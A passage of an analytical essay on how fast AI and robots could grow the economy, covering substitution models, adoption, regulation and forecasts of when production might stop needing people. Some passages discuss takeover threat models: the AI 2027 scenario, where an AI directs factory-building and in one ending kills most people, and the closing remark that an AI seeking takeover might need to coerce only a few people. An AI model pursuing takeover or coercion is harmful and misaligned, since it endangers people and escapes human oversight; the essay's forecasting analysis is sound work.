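If tasks can partly replace each other, the ceiling is higher. Suppose machine tasks start with a weight of 0.95 and human tasks with 0.05, and the elasticity is 0.5. Let *M* be machine input and *H* human input, both relative to today. Then

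*output* = 1 / (0.95 / *M* + 0.05 / *H*).

With *M* and *H* both equal to 1, output is 1. If machine input becomes unlimited, the first term vanishes and output is 20 × *H*. That makes the ceiling 20 if human input stays fixed, and 400 if it also rises 20-fold. For any elasticity *σ* below 1, the ceiling is

*H* × 20^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

| Elasticity | Maximum output if human input stays fixed | Maximum if human input rises 20-fold | Years of 30% growth needed to reach the second maximum |
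|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 23 |
| 0.67 | 400 | 8,000 | 34 |

Real machine input would be finite. If it rose 100-fold and the elasticity of substitution between machine and human input were 0.5, output would be 17 times today's level if human input stayed fixed, and 83 times if human input rose 20-fold.

Economists disagree about which row is right. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for individual tasks, because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks. The estimates also come from economies in which people did much of the work, so they may be a poor guide to one in which people do 5% of it.

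Binder's 20-fold increase in human input also depends on how one counts tasks. He appears to mean that people would keep one in 20 of the tasks they do now. By Jones and Tonetti's count, American firms had automated 81% of tasks by 2023, which leaves 19% for people. If workers are spread evenly over that 19% and people instead end up with 5% of all tasks, human input per task rises less than fourfold. Retraining people for skilled trades would also take time.

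Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by the time the machine economy had grown 20-fold. He gives no evidence for this, but the incentive would be strong, because in the weak-link model the people doing those tasks would become extremely well paid. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that rising wages eventually make it profitable to build any machine that can replace workers, however expensive it is at first. The incentive would fail only if no machine could do the work at any price, or if customers wanted a person to do it or the law required one.

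### Which tasks have to be automated

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades: comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Robots could build more factories without doing most of these jobs, or those of Binder's doctors and babysitters, but they would have to wire the factories.

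Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make more machines unaided but people are still needed to make consumer goods. This need for people doesn't slow the growth of capital. In one version, machines account for a fixed share of the cost of consumer goods, and consumption's growth rate equals that share multiplied by capital's growth rate. If the share is a third and capital grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, consumption grows at 0.2. If labour is harder to replace than in this version, consumption grows only as fast as people become more productive, however many factories there are. GDP could therefore grow slowly during an industrial explosion.

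But weak links can also occur inside the supply chain. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) argues that an industry's success in innovation depends on innovation among its suppliers, and that rapid progress in only a few industries may partly explain America's disappointing productivity growth since the 1970s. A car plant with excellent robots gains little if its suppliers haven't improved. This supports the concern about reducers and lithography mirrors more than the concern about childcare.

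### How soon the last tasks could go

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Like Binder, they find that growth explodes once the last essential tasks are automated.

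They disagree about how quickly firms will automate those links. At the starting rates in the two simulations, firms automate 1.7% or 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, so halving the number would take 41 or 17 years if the rates stayed the same. Automating 95% of the remaining tasks within a decade would require a rate of about 30% a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts automation closer to that rate, and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with the 13% it attributes to Jones's fastest scenario.

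GDP figures may not show until very late whether people will always keep some tasks. In the slower simulation, GDP looks the same for the next 75 years whether people keep some tasks or machines take them all. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula shows why. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machine input and workers who move to whatever tasks remain, output is 1 / *f*², where *f* is the share of tasks that people still do. If machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, output grows slowly at first and much faster as *f* approaches zero.

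| Share of tasks people do at the start of the year | At the end | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 4% |
| 20% | 19% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 4% | 56% |

Economic growth would look ordinary for half a century, even though automation was proceeding at a constant pace. The human hours needed to build a robot, a power plant or a chip fab, including suppliers' hours, would be a much earlier sign of automation's progress than GDP.

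### What the low forecasts assume

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work AI would affect by the average cost saving. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14%, productivity would rise by

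0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.7%

over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

This method works well when the changes are small, but its estimates of cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and the calculation leaves out robots that build robots. Binder objects that it essentially holds AI at its 2023 level for ten years and so denies the premise of AGI. He is right that it doesn't test what would happen under full automation. But Acemoglu was forecasting a particular decade, while Binder's growth calculation has no dates. Both could be right if AGI arrives after 2034.

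Small changes to the inputs also change the results substantially. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated productivity gains of 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his estimate. At that rate productivity would still rise by only about 7% in ten years, so Acemoglu's forecast would not match Binder's even with their figures.

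A more general argument for slow growth is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Rich economies have a nearly fixed supply of workers, so they rely on better technology to grow. Binder replies that an economy able to manufacture its workers needs no new ideas to grow. Trammell and Korinek's model, in which one machine can build *A* machines in a year, supports him. If *A* stays fixed and owners reinvest a constant share of output, the stock of machines grows exponentially. Growth accelerates if technology improves *A*, so robots might double in number one year and triple the next.

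Fully automated production could double every year without better technology, but the accelerating growth in Davidson and Hadshar's examples does require it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate only if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by at least 60%, assuming research continues to get harder at its past rate.

Limits on land and minerals would reduce steady growth a little. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5%. If that share is 5% and technology stays fixed, the growth rate falls by about 29% by the time the stock of machines has grown 1,000-fold. Growth would slow more sharply if a resource had no substitute, as with the oil in Binder's tables.

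### Slow adoption and knowledge nobody wrote down

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and the later ones depend on training, law and habit. They compare AI to electricity. Factories began to install electric motors in the late 19th century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings accordingly.

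Slow adoption could keep annual growth down even if output eventually rose enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years, or about 12% a year, would not count as explosive. They think automation is unlikely to take that long and consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible case. Over that period, the same rise would average 26% to 36% a year.

Binder considers a few years of slow adoption negligible next to the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That comparison is fair for office work but less so for factories, because anyone with a computer could try a chatbot in minutes, while a factory owner has to buy robots and stop the line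 to install them. New companies might be quicker, because they could design their plants for robots from the start.

A delay at every new factory slows growth, whereas a one-off delay only postpones it. If managers take five years to accept robots, the industrial explosion starts five years later but runs at the same speed. If every new plant needs two years of adjustment before it works, the delay acts like a construction lag. In the earlier example of an economy that could grow at 0.8 a year, a two-year lag cut the rate to 0.38. Binder's reply covers only the one-off delay.

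Much of this adjustment depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily write down. An experienced operator may recognise a worn bearing by its sound or know which valve sticks in cold weather. An AI trained on manuals would miss such things.

Copying would weaken the objection about tacit knowledge. For years, under its "Copy Exactly!" policy, the chipmaker Intel reproduced the equipment and settings of a successful fab in minute detail at new ones, whether or not the engineers knew which details mattered. Robots could also share what each one learned. Tacit knowledge should therefore delay the first fully automated plant of each kind much more than the tenth. Companies could test this by building a second automated plant without sending experienced staff from the first, and measuring how much sooner it reached full output than the first did.

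Trial and error would still take time, as it does when engineers raise a fab's yield. More laboratories can test many designs at once, but they cannot shorten a test of whether a part lasts a year. Simulations help where engineers understand the physics well. These delays matter little for a factory that copies existing equipment, but much more for robots and materials nobody has made yet.

### Who would buy the output

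One reader of *The AI industrial explosion* asked why human demand wouldn't limit growth, since companies now produce things because somebody eventually wants them. If the economy doubled every month, the reader asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Another doubted that people could afford the products. Robots might push down wages while the boom raised the prices of energy and materials. Interest rates might also soar, and workers who had moved to worse-paid jobs could be unable to repay or refinance their debts.

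When wages fall, the income from production goes to the owners of the machines, who could spend it on consumer goods or more machines. During an industrial explosion, most buyers would be other factories. For example, a steelworks would sell to a robot maker, which would sell to a mine. The number of factories could therefore grow even if households bought none of this output.

The objection is stronger over longer periods. Investors build factories because they expect to sell something eventually, so they might stop if they thought people would soon have all they wanted. In a standard model,

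*growth of consumption* = (return on investment − impatience) / *η*,

where *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer for *η* was 1.35. If investment returns 0.59 a year and impatience is 0.01, consumption grows at 0.43. With an *η* of 10 it would grow at only 0.06. Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating in their model unless *η* rises without limit, and quickly, as people get richer.

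The economists in the survey were judging what happens when ordinary incomes rise, so their answers are weak evidence about people 100 times as rich. People that rich might stop wanting more goods, but this is a distant concern while most of the world is poor. The harder problem is whether people without wages would receive any of the output, which depends on taxes, public benefits and who owns the machines.

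Governments can also keep demand high without consumers. In 1944 the US military took roughly two-fifths of the country's output while petrol and meat were rationed for households. Readers who replied to the question about cars suggested that demand could come from arms races or from projects to remake the world according to an ideology, neither of which has a natural upper limit. The reader who had asked it objected that these were special cases rather than a normal continuation of today's economy. That is a good objection to forecasts that take demand for granted, though rivalry between states makes at least an arms race easy to imagine.

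The reader who asked about debts raised the more immediate problem that, in the first few years, some people could lose their wages before cheap goods arrived, and a wave of defaults could damage the banks that finance new factories. High interest rates would stop much ordinary house building, which would free builders for industrial work. A financial crisis could interrupt the boom, but the machines already built would remain.

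### Regulation and consent

Governments could refuse to allow fully automated production or self-replicating factories. Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways to slow AI: restricting large training runs, banning AI from certain kinds of work, and using copyright law to keep data from developers. Rules can hold back a useful technology for decades without a world treaty, as they have with nuclear power. Germany even closed its last reactors in 2023.

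Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because AI promises far larger economic gains and a military advantage. Arms control has slowed the spread of those weapons without stopping it. They also describe how England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Rules on training AI may become harder to enforce too, since better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computing.

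Mines, steelworks and power lines are much harder to hide than software because satellites can photograph them. Governments could therefore limit automated production by regulating these sites, even if they lost control of the AI. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so if one American state or one country refused, another would accept and collect the profits. This is convincing for an automated economy that already makes everything it needs. Until then, every country needs chips, and only ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced ones, so a few governments acting together could hold back everyone else for years.

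Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder describes yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. This is plausible for rules that raise costs, because the American factories in Binder's data already had to meet safety and pollution standards, and the data include the equipment needed to do so. The effect of rules that cause delays depends on when the delay occurs. Permits issued before construction need not slow steady growth if companies apply early enough, but an inspection after construction leaves a finished factory idle. In the example economy with a half-year construction lag, waiting another year at each new plant would lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to about 20.

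A limit on the number of approvals would be far more restrictive. If regulators had only enough staff to approve 100 plants a year, the number of plants would grow linearly, by 100 a year, however many robots were available, as with the factory with capped imports. AI could help regulators read applications, but only if the law let it make or speed up decisions.

Safety rules would probably slow growth most while people and robots shared a workplace. An emergency stop usually cuts the power, which is fine for an arm bolted to the floor but could make a two-legged robot fall on someone. Fences prevent this, but they also stop people and robots from working side by side. A plant with no workers would need fewer of these precautions, though its neighbours would still care about fires, noise and polluted water.

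Workers can also resist. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and won a six-year contract that keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Several Chinese ports already run automated terminals, so the contract shows that a union can block machines that work, provided the employer, like a port, can't move elsewhere. A new robot factory could open in a country with weaker unions.

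Such resistance would be most effective in the early years, while robots were scarce. Unions could demand limits on robots as a condition of building the first automated plants. Voters might support those limits, particularly if prices were rising and office workers were losing their jobs. Governments would then have to weigh these demands against the fear of falling behind a rival, and Binder's tables cannot be used to predict which would prevail.

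## When production could stop needing people

Binder's growth calculations begin on the day machines can do every job, so they contain no calendar dates. Other forecasters do give dates, but often for different events. Three milestones are easy to mix up:

- Capable robots: machines can do most manual tasks about as well and as cheaply as people. A laboratory could reach this milestone with a handful of robots that people built by hand.
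- An unstaffed robot supply chain: machines make and repair robots without human workers, from the ore to the final test. They may still buy chips and electricity from industries that employ people.
- A self-sustaining chain: machines also make the chips and power plants, and can replace and expand the whole system without people.

Robots might be able to do most manual work years before production stops needing people. In Denain and Rivière's scenario for 2030, for example, robots can already do most manual work, but people still run the factories that make the robots.

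### Most AGI forecasts leave out physical work

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of experts and of superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI could qualify without being able to do even simple physical tasks.

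The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, also leaves manual work out of its definition of AGI. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. The group's dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

One well-known AGI question includes a physical test. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has run *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) for almost seven years. Its criteria include passing a two-hour conversation test, in which human judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the system as a machine, and assembling a detailed model of a 1970s Ferrari from written instructions. The median estimate was June 2033 in October 2025 and October 2032 by July 2026.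 Assembling a model car is much easier than maintaining a steelworks, so this date marks at best an early sign of capable robots.

Surveys that ask about all human labour get much later dates, depending on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people react to the two questions. Both questions were about feasibility, so neither date includes the time needed to build the machines.

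### Robot questions and company targets

Epoch AI and Metaculus launched a series of robotics questions alongside Denain and Rivière's report. In mid-October 2026, forecasters expected commercially available robots to assemble IKEA furniture by themselves in November 2029 and a personal computer in February 2030, according to Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*. They expected general-purpose robots to build a small house in August 2032. They gave a 60% chance that an organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

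The house question comes closest to testing for capable robots, because building a house involves many trades and an untidy site. But the robots could use timber, cement and wiring that people had made. Only 16 people have answered the house question and 32 the furniture question. In June, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. By October it had moved six months earlier, but the number of forecasters had also risen from 19 to 23, so a few newcomers could account for some of the change.

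The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much more sceptical. He predicts that robots in real use will still be far less dexterous than human hands after 2036. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of hard manipulation tasks that robots beat within months. He was surprised by how well they judged force with cameras alone, for instance by watching how far a knife presses into the bread when spreading peanut butter. This is good evidence that robots don't need a human sense of touch for such tasks. It doesn't refute Brooks, because a robot can succeed in a demonstration and still fail too often for a factory.

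Company targets mostly concern output. Musk's goal of making 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027 doesn't cover how many people would make them, and Terafab's target of volume production in 2028 is for a fab with thousands of staff. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 concerns desk work.

### Forecasts of an economy without workers

The fastest well-known timetable comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, an AI company announces AGI in July 2027. A year later, a superintelligent AI uses phones and smart glasses to direct people building factories in zones where governments have waived most rules. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, which is more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible two years later with human managers.

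By late 2029, people in the scenario realise they are obsolete, though a few still supply the robots with things like scrap equipment. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. The AI could survive their deaths only if its production chain could sustain itself without people, or very nearly so.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now estimate that AI is progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If the whole scenario slowed to match, the late-2029 date would move to between mid-2030 and late 2031. But their comparison mostly covers software and computing, and factories could fall further behind the scenario.

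The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, for a decade. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Production could still need some of that 8%, for example to repair the robots.

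Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has made the most direct forecast of a self-sustaining chain. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she asked when AI systems could make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres. She thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

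The journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the question with her for Asterisk. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10–20%. His median estimate was 50 years.

| Forecast | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2050 | AGI in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | Mostly cognitive tests, plus a model car |
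| Metaculus, robots build a small house | August 2032 | Roughly capable robots |
| AI researchers, every task | 2047 | Capable robots and AGI, if someone builds them |
| AI researchers, every occupation | 2116 | The same |
| *AI 2027*, people obsolete | Late 2029 | Roughly an unstaffed robot supply chain |
| Cotra, more likely than not | By early 2036 | A self-sustaining chain |
| Lee, median | About 2076 | A self-sustaining chain |

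### Why Cotra and Lee are 40 years apart

Cotra suspects that software keeps today's humanoid robots from being very useful. If so, better AI could quickly make the existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware, especially the hands, is also far from good enough, and that durability matters even more. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week would be uneconomic even if its AI were excellent.

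Lee bases much of his caution on robots that already worked. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship, a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. The robots seemed ready to spread everywhere and needed no obvious breakthrough. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed their spread.

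Automation may spread differently in chip production than in delivered lunches, because the profits are much larger. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and their equipment suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to add no more than a couple of years once the technology is good enough. If suppliers moved too slowly, AI companies could take over the work. This forecast seems reasonable for software and chip design but is harder to believe for the whole supply chain, given that the chip industry has taken over eight years on average to put new equipment standards into use.

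Lee also expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, since a simple machine with a helper is often cheaper than a robot that can do everything. The helpers would be scattered across the world because they have to be where the work is, such as at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space with a cable. Lee guesses that an AI-run society would still need tens of millions of people at a stage when Cotra thinks thousands might be enough.

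In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation. At "adequacy", machines could keep producing something after people left, however slowly. At "parity", losing the machines would slow production more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", production would speed up if people left. For AI research, she expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. Automating chips, fabs and power plants would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. But that rollout includes gearboxes, lithography mirrors and power lines, so it could easily take longer than the research.

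She also allows for a route without large robots, in which superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a new technology of this kind could take decades to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra as expecting molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of vast numbers of superhuman AIs, and argues that forecasters should think harder about what it would take to build such technologies.

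### Building a date

A forecast for a self-sustaining chain is easier to examine as a sum:

*date* = arrival of AGI + delay to reliable manipulation + robot ramp-up + extra time to close the chip chain.

Adding the manipulation delay to the date of AGI gives the date when capable robots arrive. Adding the ramp-up time to that gives the date when the robot supply chain can run without staff. The last term is only the extra time that chips and energy need after that.

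The early and late cases below are illustrations rather than predictions. The early case starts with AGI in 2030, the year superintelligence would have arrived in *AI 2040* if there had been no deal. It allows one year for robots to manipulate objects reliably, because Binder expects capable robots to arrive with AGI. The three-year ramp-up is the period Denain and Rivière consider after a surge in demand. The case optimistically assumes that robots also take over the mines and parts suppliers in that time. The last two years roughly match the time Musk allows for Terafab.

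The late case takes its AGI date of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute. It allows ten years for reliable robotic manipulation because Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases a decade ago and then took unpredictably long to handle the rest. It allows another 15 years to go from a working prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots, which is the midpoint of Lee's guess. The ten years for the chip supply chain would allow two successive rounds of building fabs and their equipment, plus some time to learn what the human staff knew. That could be too short, since Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs.

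| Input | Early case | Late case | Early case with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | 2030 | 2050 | 2056 |
| Delay to reliable manipulation | 1 year | 10 years | 2045 |
| Robot ramp-up | 3 years | 15 years | 2048 |
| Extra time for the chip chain | 2 years | 10 years | 2044 |
| Self-sustaining chain | 2036 | 2085 | – |

In the early case, capable robots arrive in 2031 and an unstaffed robot supply chain in 2034; in the late case, they arrive in 2060 and 2075. The 2034 date matches Cotra's forecast but doesn't confirm it, because other reasonable inputs could easily move that date by several years.

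The date of AGI affects the result more than any other single input, accounting for 20 of the 49 years between the two cases. The three physical delays account for the other 29, so someone who knew exactly when AGI would arrive could still be decades wrong about production. AGI in 2030 followed by the slow delays would give 2065, nine years later than AGI in 2050 followed by the fast ones.

The inputs also depend on each other. If AGI takes until 2050, engineers will have had another 25 years to improve robots without its help, and the ten-year manipulation delay might disappear. The late case would then end in 2075. Companies could also automate fabs while still expanding robot production. If the two steps overlapped completely, the early case would end in 2034.

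Adding up the most likely delays tends to give a date that is too early, because a delay can exceed its estimate by much more than it can fall short. Suppose each of the three delays is equally likely to last one, two or nine years, independently. The median of each is two years, so adding the medians gives six. But there is a 70% chance that at least one delay lasts nine years, and the median total is 12. The sum also leaves out wars and bans. A blockade of Taiwan, for instance, could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

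### Signs to watch for

Long unattended runs would be good evidence only if they included repairs. FANUC's machines could already run for 30 days without supervision in 2003. If a plant has a major breakdown every two years on average, it has a 96% chance of getting through any given month without one, but only a 61% chance of getting through a year. A useful report would cover many plants for at least a year and list every breakdown and whether a person fixed it.

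State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* lists other evidence from customers, including how many renew their contracts, how much they use the robots, how often people intervene and how much maintenance the robots need. A customer's second purchase after a year of repairs is better evidence than the announcement of a pilot project.

The number of human hours needed to build each robot would show whether production was becoming less dependent on people. With the staffing planned for Agility's RoboFab and the output Denain and Rivière assume, each humanoid would take about 170 hours of work at the plant, not counting work at suppliers. If that number halved every year, it would take more than seven years to fall to one hour. If it fell by only 20% a year while output doubled, the industry would need 60% more workers every year, and a shortage of people could eventually stop the expansion.

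In fabs, the most informative change would be machines servicing other machines. Lam Research's Dextro still needs an operator, so the next step would be a robot that changes worn parts overnight without one. After that, a robot would have to diagnose a fault nobody had seen before. Robots installing an EUV machine without ASML's engineers would be even stronger evidence, because every new leading-edge fab depends on that work.

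The share of imported parts should fall too, counting a part as imported if people helped to make it, whatever country it comes from. UBTECH advertises that over 93% of the supply chain for its Walker S3 robot is Chinese, and forecasters on Metaculus expect Chinese companies to ship about 67% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. Both figures could reach 100% with people still working at every supplier, so the hours people spend making purchased parts would be a better measure.

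Cotra and Lee disagree about which kinds of automation would show that production could stop needing people. Lee would take a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because factories could redesign their equipment with bigger knobs. If specialised machines improved quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation that took over more of the work. She also wants somebody to plot the progress of robot hands and to find out how many people, from miners to chip-factory technicians, keep today's AI systems running, which she guesses is tens of millions.

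She would track that number rather than wait for it to reach zero. Once it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI system trying to take over might need to coerce or recruit only a small group of people.
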